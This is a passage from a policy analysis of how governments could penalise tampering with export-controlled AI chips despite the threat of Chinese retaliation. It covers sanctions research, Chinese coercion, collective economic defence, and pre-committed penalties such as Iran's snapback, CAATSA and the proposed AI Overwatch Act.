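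Morgan and Kobayashi's other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that each side carefully weighs the other's costs. They tested a bargaining model in which the sender doesn't know how tough its target is. In the model, a target that resists even though sanctions would hurt it badly must be tough, so the sender should be less willing to impose them. Actual senders were more willing to impose sanctions when they expected them to cost the target a lot. Targets gave in less often when sanctions would be expensive for the sender, which is consistent with targets expecting the sender to back down, but this result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for other factors.

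Their suggested explanation, which they did not test, is that companies bear the costs and adapt. A firm that loses a foreign supplier finds another, changes its business or closes. Most of the damage comes early, and once the target's firms have absorbed it, the government gains little by conceding. They also measured costs crudely, using coders who graded expected costs from press reports as minor, major or severe, and then merging the top two grades. Advanced chips may be an exception if Camba is right that controls on them regain force with each new generation of chips.

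### How often targets retaliate

Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* used the TIES sanctions dataset to estimate how often sanctioned states imposed sanctions in return within 365 days. They did so 73 times, in roughly 7 per cent of cases. Twenty of the 73 were against the United States and seven against China.

The risk of retaliation depended heavily on the relative size of the two economies. The predicted chance was about 1 per cent when the sender's economy was more than a hundred times larger than the target's, and 12 per cent when the sender's economy was less than a third of the target's. Support from an international organisation kept the chance below 2 per cent in both situations. Organisations might prefer to back sanctions that were unlikely to provoke retaliation anyway, but Mertens allowed for this in further tests and found the same pattern.

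Mertens uses the United States and China as an example of two economies of similar size. The study compared years with and without sanctions between the same two countries. Between economies of equal size, imposing sanctions without an organisation's support raised the chance of sanctions from the other side in a given year by about six percentage points. Threatening sanctions had no measurable effect.

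China responded to American chip controls much more regularly than that between 2023 and 2025. But Combs's timeline of those years starts from Chinese measures, so it would leave out any American measures that drew no response.

Mertens infers retaliation from timing, because governments often don't say they are retaliating. This method would count China's robot controls of November 2026 as retaliation for the American rule on remote access to chips, whatever their real cause. It would also miss retaliation that came 13 months later.

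Retaliation is easier to trace in ordinary trade disputes, where governments publish the date and product of each measure. *Retaliation Through Temporary Trade Barriers*, by Ostry, Papageorgiou and Wibaux, uses daily data on 25 economies and 1,220 subsectors from 1989 to 2019. In these data, retaliation within the same year was more common than earlier research had suggested. Larger countries retaliated more, and they often targeted different industries from the one in dispute. China's use of minerals to answer chip controls fits that pattern, though a trade barrier protecting an industry usually carries lower stakes than a security measure.

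### Counting Chinese coercion

Researchers disagree about how often China has used coercion. CNAS (2018) drew on nine cases since 2010. Reynolds and Goodman (2023), in *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, a report for the think tank CSIS, examined eight, against Japan, Norway, the Philippines, Mongolia, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Lithuania. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Statement before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China* gives 67 cases in a decade. Part of the difference comes from purpose, since a think tank examining cases closely needs fewer than a group building a database. Counting is also difficult because, as CNAS notes, Beijing often relies on informal measures, so researchers have to decide whether a delayed shipment was a punishment or an ordinary customs delay.

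The CSIS report judges that China's coercion "simply is not very effective". Later CSIS testimony, *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*, added that pressure can backfire by pushing countries to find other markets and align more closely with Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), however, says that some targets give in to some of Beijing's demands, which encourages China to try again.

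Eight cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. If pressure worked one time in five, a researcher who looked at eight cases would still find no successes about one time in six. The date of the count also matters, because Reynolds and Goodman published in March 2023, before a new Lithuanian government came to regret the country's policy on Taiwan. Lithuania would now be harder to count as a failure for Beijing.

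Retaliation can also succeed without making the target reverse its decision. Reynolds and Goodman think China's actions probably deter other countries from adopting policies that would anger Beijing. If a government sees what happened to Lithuania and decides not to host a Taiwanese office, Beijing gets what it wanted without pressuring that government, so this would not be counted as a case.

### Penalties that never enter the record

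The same thing can happen with penalties. Suppose there are 100 breaches of chip safeguards. The injured government expects little retaliation in 60 of them and heavy retaliation in the other 40. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Little retaliation expected | Heavy retaliation expected |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 60 | 40 |
| Penalties threatened in public | 50 | 5 |
| Penalties imposed | 45 | 4 |
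| Share of public threats carried out | 90% | 80% |
| Share of breaches punished | 75% | 10% |

The government imposed 4 penalties for the 40 dangerous breaches. It would have imposed 30 if it had punished them as often as the others, so fear prevented 26 penalties. A researcher working from news reports would see only one abandoned threat from the dangerous group. Across both groups, the reports would show 55 threats, 49 of them carried out, with only a small difference between the dangerous breaches and the others, so fear would seem hardly to matter. The five threats the government made over dangerous breaches were probably unusual, perhaps because those breaches were especially serious, so they are weak evidence about the other 35.

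This selection bias also makes retaliation look rarer than it would be if governments punished every breach. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 5 per cent in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. Retaliation would follow about 9 per cent of the 49 penalties imposed, compared with 27 per cent if the government had punished all 100 breaches. Mertens's low rates may partly reflect such caution, since weaker senders were less likely to carry out their threats.

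*Sanctions and Alternate Markets* argues that governments use sanctions less when the target could easily trade with someone else, because they expect the sanctions to do little harm. A government that doesn't impose a penalty may therefore have thought it would be useless, rather than feared retaliation.

### Designs that recover some of the missing cases

TIES records threats as well as sanctions, so it includes targets that concede early and senders that back down in public. This lets researchers separate the ways a threat may end. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* follows American threats from 1960 to 2010 and records for each year whether the threat continued, the target gave in, or the United States backed down or imposed sanctions. This avoids treating a retreat and an imposed sanction as the same kind of failure, but it still covers only public threats.

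To get closer to silent restraint, researchers also have to include times when nobody made a threat. *sanctionsData*, a dataset built from TIES, includes periods in which the relationship between two countries did not change. Morgan and Kobayashi likewise checked their results against about 847,000 observations, one for each possible pair of sender and target in each year, and their conclusions barely changed. They used a Heckman model, which estimates together which cases enter the sample and what happens in those cases, and adjusts the second estimate if unmeasured factors affect both.

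A Heckman model works best with a variable that affects whether a case enters the sample but has no direct effect on the outcome. One such variable in Mertens was how long the sender spent making threats before it acted. That choice is questionable, because a long wait also gives the target time to prepare its retaliation. Including every pair of countries creates another problem. Most pairs had nothing to quarrel about in most years, so the absence of a threat usually gives no information about fear.

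Company reports and earnings calls can reveal pressure that governments deny or never announce. Micron told investors how much revenue China's security review had put at risk, and Nvidia blamed politics for the H20 sales it did not make. But a company that still hopes to sell in China has reason to be careful about what it says, and a private company such as TechInsights does not have to publish anything. Company disclosures also provide better evidence of what retaliation did to firms than of what a government decided not to do.

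A better study would start from a list of breaches and count how many drew a penalty. Some American laws make this partly possible by requiring officials to judge every year whether countries are spreading nuclear weapons, trafficking drugs or sponsoring terrorism. A researcher could compare those findings with the sanctions that followed, though officials who fear the consequences of a finding may avoid making one. The tampering reports required by the Chip Security Act would form a similar list for governed chips. If the Commerce Department published the number of reports each year, outsiders could compare it with the number of penalties.

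## Collective defence against economic coercion

Governments might impose some of the penalties they now quietly drop if they did not have to face retaliation alone. Under collective defence, the whole group responds when one member's economy is attacked. Members can share the victim's losses, for instance by lending it money or sending it minerals from their own stocks. They can also put pressure on the attacker by jointly restricting trade with it.

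In the earlier model, sharing losses lowers *R*, the damage retaliation does to the punisher, and joint pressure lowers *p*, the chance of retaliation. An ally that counts only half the benefit of a penalty as its own will accept at most a 10 per cent chance of retaliation. Suppose the actual chance is 30 per cent. If partners covered half the damage, the ally's limit would rise to 20 per cent, still below the actual chance. If a joint threat instead halved the chance to 15 per cent, it would still exceed the ally's limit of 10. With both measures, the ally faces a 15 per cent chance and accepts up to 20, so it imposes the penalty.

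### An economic Article 5

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Jonas Parello-Plesner of the Alliance of Democracies Foundation proposed an economic equivalent in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *An Economic Article 5 to Counter China*. He cited a European precedent for sharing losses. After Russia repeatedly threatened to cut off gas, EU countries passed laws and paid for equipment that let them reverse the flow and supply one another.

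Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, proposed a fuller version in *Memo on an 'Economic Article 5' to counter authoritarian coercion* (2022). Under their plan, a democracy could call on the group when an authoritarian state used trade to force a policy choice on it. Blocked exports or imports would qualify, as would disguised measures such as unusually harsh inspections. Members would then consult, as NATO members do when one feels threatened, and choose countermeasures no larger than the coercion. The victim would get credit lines and help finding other suppliers and customers.

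In Rasmussen and Daalder's scenario, China puts pressure on one member, the others condemn it, and if China persists they all impose countermeasures at once. China threatens the whole group, then backs down for fear of serious economic harm. The scenario assumes Beijing would give way to public pressure from its main rivals, but Drezner's work on sanctions suggests it would resist, as Russia has since 2022.

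The help Lithuania received gives some idea of how loss-sharing works. According to Rasmussen and Daalder, the United States signed a $600 million export credit agreement with Lithuania, and the European Commission approved €130 million in support that let affected companies borrow up to €5 million each. Such loans keep a company going, but the company still bears the loss.

Australia recovered mostly by finding other buyers. After it called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, China restricted imports of its barley, beef, coal, copper and wine. Coal sales to China fell almost to zero, but by early 2021 sales to India, Japan, South Korea and others had nearly doubled and made up for the loss. Wine exports still had not fully recovered in 2022. Partners can fairly easily buy a victim's coal, but they cannot help it replace magnets if they have none to supply.

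### Cha's plan for counter-pressure

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, puts more weight on the threat of retaliation. In *Collective Resilience* (2023), he proposed that countries China has bullied should promise to retaliate together if it acts against any one of them. They would restrict "high-dependence trade", meaning goods that China relies on them to supply. Even a country that depends heavily on China overall may sell it something it needs.

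Rasmussen and Daalder note that Australian iron ore, for example, remained vital to China during the two countries' dispute because China had no reliable alternative, so a threat to withhold it might have worried Beijing. But China bought 37 per cent of Australia's exports in 2020, and Australia kept selling the ore. A country is unlikely to give up its largest customer to help a partner unless others compensate it for the losses.

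A member's share of China's imports can also exaggerate its leverage, because China may make the same product at home, have stockpiles or be able to buy from a country outside the group. The best targets would be goods that only members make, such as advanced chipmaking machines, but the United States and its allies already restrict many of those.

Cha has since counted far more cases than the studies that found between eight and 67. In a lecture reported by fnnews (2026), he said that China had used economic coercion more than 600 times in 25 years, against 18 countries and 470 companies. His 2026 book with co-authors, described in Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, also counts pressure on individuals. A group that answered every case, about two a month, would always be in a dispute with China. It would therefore need a threshold for responding, and Beijing could keep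 its pressure just below it.

In a newsletter post on Cha's proposal, Drezner wrote that most targets of China's pressure had not made major changes to their alignment and had offered "rhetorical and symbolic commitments" at best. If so, Cha's plan would risk a wider trade conflict to prevent fairly small concessions. But the plan's benefit could be larger in a tampering case, because a state that backed down on one penalty could weaken the safeguards everywhere.

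### What governments have agreed

In 2023 the G7 set up a platform for coordinating against economic coercion. Members can use it to consult and share information, but it does not oblige them to impose countermeasures.

At their June 2026 summit in Évian, G7 leaders pledged to coordinate a response if their access to critical minerals was restricted (Law360, *G7 Leaders Pledge To Secure Critical Mineral Supply Chains*). They also set a target of buying less than 60 per cent of their rare earths from any single supplier outside the G7 by 2030, and founded an alliance to coordinate investment (ANI, *G7 Declaration to Strengthen Critical Minerals Supply Chains*, 2026). The IEA will lead a monitoring platform, and members will align their stockpiling (Francis, *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip*, 2026). However, Fitzgerald (*G7 balances co-ordination and competition with critical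 minerals alliance*, 2026) notes that the communiqué concentrates on nickel and lithium, which would not help a country that had lost its supply of magnets.

The United States is also building a strategic minerals reserve called Project Vault, with support from its Export-Import Bank. In September 2026 the commodities trader Mercuria committed $500 million to it (Sinha 2026, *Mercuria commits $500 million to US strategic minerals reserve initiative*). The reserve is meant for American industry, and an ally would need a separate agreement to draw on it.

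Governments have made less progress on price floors, which would stop cheap Chinese supply from bankrupting new refineries. Suppose a Chinese plant can process a batch of ore for $100 and a new Western plant for $150, which is roughly the gap in running costs that the IEA found. A floor of $150 inside a trading bloc would keep the Western plant in business, but buyers would pay an extra $50 on every batch, even if China never cut off supplies. Vice President JD Vance proposed such a bloc in February 2026. By June the talks had run into difficulties over cost and governance, and G7 allies were sceptical, according to *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* (Payne and Scheyder, 2026).

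The largest sum comes from the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India). In May 2026 its foreign ministers said they intended to mobilise up to $20 billion for mining, processing and recycling critical minerals, according to the US State Department's *2026 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting In New Delhi* (2026). The figure combines public and private money and includes existing efforts, so it doesn't show how much is new. Although it covers all critical minerals, it is only a third of the IEA's estimate for diversifying magnet rare earths alone. On price mechanisms, the partners agreed only to consider whether they were feasible.

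Washington has also made many bilateral deals. It signed a minerals framework with Qatar on 23 November 2026 and one with the United Arab Emirates in February. An American development agency and an Emirati wealth fund launched a $1.8 billion minerals consortium in 2025, and MP Materials is working with the Saudi company Maaden on a rare-earth refinery, according to The National's *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework* (2026). The wider American groupings are not binding. They include Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for AI and chips, and FORGE, a minerals forum launched in February. In August, the US Trade Representative's office was still considering a binding minerals agreement, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Building the Coalition of a Plurilateral Trade Agreement* (2026).

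These efforts have added little refining capacity so far. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025, as plants opened in the United States and Malaysia, according to IEA figures in Hindustan Times' *China's lead in critical minerals*. Another IEA estimate is still above 90 per cent. If the share kept falling from 85 per cent by 2.5 points a year, it would be about 72 per cent in 2030. The G7 could still meet its 60 per cent target if its members bought most of the new output. In Manila in November, Trump promised much faster progress than the refining figures show, saying that the United States would catch China "within 10 months".

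The United States has remained cautious. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump took a less combative approach than usual, largely because of China's hold on rare earths, according to experts Sinha cites. Fulco reports in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit* that the meeting still made no headway on China's mineral restrictions.

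### A country that reports tampering and loses its magnets

Suppose a medium-sized democracy has a car industry and several large data centres. It tells Washington that a Chinese-owned data centre has disabled the location reports on its governed chips, and bars the operator from buying more. Within days, Chinese officials stop reviewing the country's applications to import magnets. The numbers that follow are invented.

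The country's factories need 100 tonnes of magnets a month and hold two months' stock. Each missing tonne costs them $4 million in lost output. If the restrictions last a year and nobody helps, the country falls 1,000 tonnes short and loses $4 billion. Partners could reduce the shortage by releasing 300 tonnes from reserves and finding other suppliers for 40 tonnes a month from the fourth month.

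| Over 12 months | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Magnets needed | 1,200 |
| The country's own stock | 200 |
| Partners' reserves | 300 |
| Other suppliers | 360 |
| Still missing | 340 |

The loss falls to about $1.4 billion. If members shared it in proportion to the size of their economies, a victim that accounted for 5 per cent of the total would pay $68 million and the others almost $1.3 billion. If they only offered loans, as they mostly did for Lithuania, the victim's companies would eventually bear the whole loss.

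Partners might struggle to supply even this much. Car factories need magnets of particular shapes and grades, so a reserve of rare-earth oxide would help only if a magnet maker had spare capacity. Partners would also have to avoid sending Chinese material, because a company that passed on magnets imported under a Chinese general licence could lose its own supply. Sinha reports that some Chinese suppliers already decline to ship to the United States for fear of Beijing.

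A joint response would take longer to organise than the cut-off. Beijing could blame paperwork for the missing shipments, and the victim might need a month or two of trade figures to show that its companies were receiving nothing. If members then took two months to agree on countermeasures, the measures would begin after the victim's stock had run out. The EU could take about 15 months to respond under its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Cha's approach would save time because members would already know which goods to restrict, though each government would still have to decide to restrict them.

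Members would also have to agree on the size of the response. At $60 a kilogram, the 1,000 tonnes of magnets withheld are worth $60 million, but losing them would cause $4 billion of damage without help. Rasmussen and Daalder's rule that countermeasures should not exceed the coercion could allow either amount. China would hardly notice restrictions on $60 million of trade, while some members would probably think $4 billion too risky.

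Japan's experience in 2026 is the closest real case. China's mineral restrictions had lasted nearly a year when Takaichi met the other Quad leaders in Manila, according to *Trump announces critical minerals agreements at Quad meeting in Manila* (2026), an Al Jazeera report in Grenada Chronicle. Trump said there that the four countries had reached several minerals agreements. But the *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Australia, contains no minerals agreement and promises Japan neither supplies nor countermeasures. It expresses "grave concerns" about economic coercion but does not name China. Washington might do more for a country that was enforcing an American chip rule.

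### Who would join, and who would pay

If China stops coercing the group, every member benefits, including those that did nothing to help. Suppose the group has ten members, and each would pay 2 to join the countermeasures. Each member that joins makes future coercion less likely, which is worth 5 to the group, or 0.5 to each member. If all ten joined, the group would spend 20 and gain 50. But each member would pay 2 and get back only 0.5 from its own decision to join, so it would rather stay out. It might even profit by taking over the victim's lost sales.

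Rasmussen and Daalder concede that the necessary solidarity "does not currently exist". They would attract members by offering them better access to one another's markets, which a government that stayed out would lose. They hope this would win over countries such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which mostly avoided taking sides over Ukraine. In the example, trade benefits worth more than 1.5 would make joining worthwhile. But the benefits would have to be large for a country that sells much of its output to China, and the group would have to withhold them even from a friendly government that refused to act.

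Members also face very different risks. A country with large mineral reserves and little trade with China can vote for countermeasures at little risk, while a carmaking country could lose its supply of magnets. A possible solution is for the less exposed members to provide money and the others to restrict goods that China needs. Belgium's refusal to release Russian assets without firmer guarantees from other EU governments shows how difficult such an arrangement is.

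Members might also take more risks if they expected others to cover their losses. The group could require a government to consult its partners before acting, which Lithuania did not do. A government with secret evidence of tampering might fear leaks from a large group, as the Dutch minister did over Nexperia. A smaller group allowed to see such evidence would be easier to consult, but it would have fewer members to share the damage.

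### American tariffs on allies

The United States would have to lead any such group, and it has been putting economic pressure on its own partners. In 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent because India was buying Russian oil (Hilotin, 2026, *Quad's big critical minerals push*). In October 2026 the United States and 14 trading partners pledged to work together on excess manufacturing capacity. Some of the 14 faced a related American tariff investigation at the time (Moroses, 2026, *US, 14 Allies Pledge Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction*). Seven weeks later Washington announced its planned tariff over the same issue.

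Rasmussen and Daalder's plan covers only coercion by countries rated "not free", so it would not protect members from one another. Allies could reasonably ask why they should risk Chinese retaliation for a government that might raise tariffs on them the next month. Scott Lucas of University College Dublin told Al Jazeera that the Manila meeting showed the Quad still worked. He was not sure he would call it an alliance, though, because he did not think "the Trump folks believe in alliances".

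Governments can cooperate on one problem while disagreeing about another. India signed the Quad's minerals framework less than a year after the tariff increase, and the EU and Canada have backed sanctions on Russia during disputes with Washington. Minerals projects benefit India whatever the United States does later. But a promise to accept losses for a partner is harder to sustain during a dispute, because its value depends on the partner doing the same.

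### Would it divide the world into trade blocs?

Rasmussen and Daalder accept that their plan might speed up the separation of democratic economies from China and Russia, but argue that coercion and the war in Ukraine had already started that process. To limit the separation, they would use the mechanism only against coercion, concentrate joint investment on critical goods and leave China free to trade more if it changed its behaviour.

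Katada (2026), an international relations scholar, thinks that countries should find more suppliers and widen their trade networks instead of retaliating. In her view, this would make them less vulnerable and preserve a rules-based economy. Beijing has less reason to object to diversification than to retaliation, but *Australia-India-Japan-US Quad to build a port, unveil pact on critical minerals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that it criticised even the Quad's framework in May, saying that cooperation should not target third parties. Diversification also would not help a government that discovered tampering before the new refineries opened.

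A bloc that permanently excluded China would weaken the threat it was meant to support, because Beijing would have little left to lose by tampering or retaliating. Rasmussen and Daalder's common market of democracies could have this effect if it grew beyond critical goods. It would also leave out useful partners such as Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Freedom House rates "not free". Washington's minerals deals include all three, which makes a group based on supplies easier to assemble than one based on democracy. However, none of the three has publicly promised to join countermeasures against China.

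## Penalties fixed in advance

Even states that had promised to defend one another would have to decide, during a dispute, whether to keep the promise. Governments could instead write the penalty into a law or treaty before any breach, so that the penalty applies unless someone stops it. This is pre-commitment, or binding oneself in advance so that backing down later is difficult or impossible. Officials who fear a mineral embargo can now avoid punishing a state by doing nothing, but under a fixed penalty they would have to break a rule to do so.

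### The cost of not punishing

In the earlier model, a government punishes if the benefit *B* exceeds its direct cost *C* plus the expected damage from retaliation, *pR*. Pre-commitment adds *K*, the cost of not punishing. It might consist of a lawsuit, a fight with Congress or the anger of allies who relied on the promise. The government now punishes if

*B* + *K* > *C* + *pR*.

With the same invented numbers as before (*B* = 10, *C* = 3, *R* = 20) and an 80 per cent chance of retaliation, the right-hand side is 3 + 16 = 19, so *K* must be above 9.

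| Cost of not punishing (*K*) | Chance of retaliation below which the government punishes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 9 | 80% |
| 13 | 100% |

If only a few officials know about a breach, no court, legislator or ally can object when those officials let it pass, so *K* is close to zero whatever the law requires. A fixed penalty therefore needs a rule that makes findings of a breach public.

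Pre-commitment may also change what the target does. In an earlier example, a penalty did the target 20 units of harm and retaliating cost it another 5, so retaliation was worthwhile if it had a better than one in four chance of getting the penalty lifted. If a law cut that chance to one in ten, retaliating would gain the target 2 on average and cost it 5. Suppose *p*, the probability of retaliation, then fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The expected cost of punishing would be 9, less than the benefit of 10, so the government would punish even without *K*. But Drezner's work suggests that a long-term rival might retaliate anyway to show that it won't yield. If retaliation were certain and *K* were 15, the government would still punish, at a cost of 23 for a benefit of 10, because not punishing would leave it worse off.

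### Snapback and Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear work. If Iran broke the limits, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto new sanctions, so the negotiators included a mechanism called "snapback". If a state in the deal complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and a permanent member that wanted sanctions could veto that resolution.

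Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, analyses such clauses by asking who can trigger them, what standard that party must meet and how long they take to work. Under the Iran deal, any one participating state could trigger the clause if it believed there was "significant non-performance". The deal also had a dispute procedure, which would normally add no more than 35 days. Galbraith thought the benefits of the low threshold outweighed its drawbacks in this case, but recommended higher thresholds in most future resolutions, such as requiring two permanent members to act together.

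The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that leaving a non-binding political arrangement had not changed its rights under the resolution. The other participants disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Chinese and Russian proposal to delay the decision until April 2026 failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

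The penalty came 30 days after the complaint, but more than six years after inspectors first verified, in July 2019, that Iran was exceeding the limits. Snapback removed the veto, but the three European governments could still delay. They had a reason to, because Iranian officials had suggested that Iran might respond by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The power to trigger snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, so by August waiting much longer would have meant losing it for good. In the model's terms, the deadline raised *K*. Israel and the United States had also attacked Iranian nuclear sites that June, so the deadline may not be the only reason the three governments acted.

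The legitimacy of the penalty remained in dispute after snapback. China, Russia and Iran wrote to the Security Council that the Europeans had stopped keeping their own commitments and so had no right to complain. Governments that take this view can refuse to enforce the sanctions. The threat of snapback also failed to keep Iran within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them after the United States left the deal and announced the return of its own sanctions. By then Iran was already suffering much of the harm that compliance was supposed to spare it.

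### American laws that required sanctions

The Glenn amendment, an American law, required sanctions on almost any country that newly tested a nuclear weapon and did not let the president waive them. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested two weeks later and received the same sanctions, which cut off arms sales, most aid and American government credit.

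The penalty came quickly but soon weakened. In July Congress exempted credits for farm exports, because American wheat growers feared losing sales to Pakistan. In October it gave the president temporary power to waive the sanctions, which Clinton used within weeks. Congress later made that power permanent. George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban. Neither country had to retaliate to get this relief. The pressure came from American exporters and from Washington's other plans, which belong to *C* in the model.

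The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) of 2017 requires sanctions on anyone who knowingly makes a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. The president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve. But officials must first decide that a purchase is significant, and the law sets no firm deadline for that decision. Washington sanctioned a Chinese military procurement agency in September 2018, about nine months after the agency received Russian fighter jets. Turkey began receiving Russian S-400 air defences in July 2019, and Trump waited 17 months to impose the sanctions. He acted only after Congress passed a defence bill that would order him to do so within 30 days. Washington had expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme within days of the first delivery, though no law required it.

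India ordered the same air defences in 2018 and began receiving them in 2021, but Washington did not sanction it. The United States wanted India as a partner against China, so sanctioning it would have harmed American interests more than sanctioning a Chinese agency. These cases may understate CAATSA's effect. In January 2018 the State Department claimed that governments had already abandoned several billion dollars' worth of Russian arms purchases because of the law, though the department had an interest in saying so.

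### The EU's deficit rules

EU rules limit government deficits to 3 per cent of national output, and euro countries that persistently exceed the limit can face fines. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving France and Germany a step closer to fines, but the member states' finance ministers rejected the recommendation and suspended the procedure. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension in 2004, but it could not make ministers vote for penalties, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

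After the euro debt crisis, governments reversed the voting rule. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. France and Germany, which escaped punishment in 2003, proposed a similar design in October 2026 for answering economic coercion. The reversed vote did not lead to fines. In 2016 the Commission found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, but it recommended a fine of zero. The reform had made the Commission reluctant instead of the ministers, because it could no longer blame them for a fine it recommended.

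| Mechanism | Did the penalty fall? | Delay | Who escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Yes, in 2025 | Over six years after the first verified breach; 30 days after the complaint | Iran for six years; states that reject the sanctions can still ignore them |
| Glenn amendment | Yes, on India and Pakistan | Days | Both, in part within months and fully from these sanctions by 2001 |
| CAATSA | Yes, on China and Turkey | About nine and 17 months | India |
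| EU deficit rules, 2003 | No | – | France and Germany |
| EU deficit rules after 2011 | A finding, but a fine of zero | – | Spain and Portugal |

These laws and treaties worked fastest when a public event, such as a nuclear explosion, triggered the penalty. When somebody first had to make a finding, officials could delay the penalty by not making one. Chip tampering is much closer to the second case.

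### Enforcement in proposals for AI agreements

One proposal would cut off chips by default, so that nobody has to announce a sanction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify countries that properly regulate the training of the most powerful AI systems, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield also suggests that regulators could inspect data centres for tampering, including with location tracking.

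A country that lost its certificate would find it harder to call the result an attack, because it would be treated like any other uncertified country. But the agency would still have to withdraw the certificate, and its member governments could pressure it not to. They could also certify a powerful country too generously, much as the Commission was lenient with Spain and Portugal.

Hardware could take the decision to punish away from officials. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) compares chip licences and built-in limits on computation to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying a worker. These tools would block a breach in advance. The paper compares seizing illegal chips or fining data centres to a later demand for unpaid tax. A chip that needed a valid licence to run would stop as soon as the licence lapsed. This would not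 affect an owner who had successfully disabled the licence check, so tampering would still need a response from outside the chip.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that agreements alone can restrain great powers. They describe a halt to AI development without verification as "toothless" and expect states to break treaties not backed by the threat of force. They argue that rivals already deter one another through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that tries to dominate others with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. The rivals' possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or power plants, and then wider hostilities. They say states should explain these steps to one another in advance and make their readiness to act common knowledge, so that nobody misreads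 an attack.

MAIM resembles a fixed penalty because the target knows what to expect, but nothing obliges a leader to take any step. The higher steps would also raise *R*, because they would invite far worse retaliation than a refusal to sell chips. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building up the ability to launch cyberattacks, partly because some attacks leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble. That would reduce the risk of retaliation, but a victim who mistook sabotage for an ordinary technical fault would not know it had been punished. MAIM addresses attempts at AI dominance, and a government would find it hard to justify sabotage over a few hundred altered chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections, which could still help with tampering.

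### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is close to adopting a narrower form of pre-commitment. The AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict the president's power to loosen chip controls, is due to go into the annual defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act.

The US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have given Congress 30 days' notice of each licence to sell AI chips to China and let it block the sale by joint resolution. Because the president can veto such a resolution, blocking a sale would usually have required a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A month later, a House committee approved a version that also banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

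The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, provides that the Commerce Department "shall deny" licences for the strongest chips, and it contains no waiver. The limit is a total processing performance of 21,000, as in the January 2026 licensing rule, but only 4,800 for chips that companies first market after 1 January 2026. Nvidia therefore could not sell Chinese buyers a new chip designed to fall just below the higher limit. For weaker chips, officials would have to certify that the government had no information linking the buyer to Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber work. The sale would also need enforceable safeguards against such use, which would be hard to claim if the buyer had disabled safeguards before.

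The ban is temporary. The April text would let officials redefine the chips 24 months after a required strategy report, if an interagency committee agreed by majority vote and the officials first consulted Congress. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the version that entered the Senate's defence bill in July as an 18-month ban, and Eastland gives 18 months as the minimum in the December version.

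The Act would apply whatever China does, so it would not punish tampering. It would still change the bargaining over a penalty. A president could not offer Blackwell chips to end a mineral embargo, so Beijing would have less to gain from imposing one. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the Act could also make it harder for future administrations to loosen restrictions on sales to China. But, as with earlier bans, Beijing would also have less to lose by tampering. The April text would cancel existing licences for sales to Chinese buyers, which Beijing might treat as a new breach of the truce.

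Fixing penalties in advance moves the political fight to when lawmakers write the rule. Eastland reports that Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. A year later the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive had weakened that opposition. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the administration had worked with lawmakers on the bills without endorsing them. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending. That gives the rule a *K* from the start, at least for a president who has also said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China.

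### A graduated schedule for tampering

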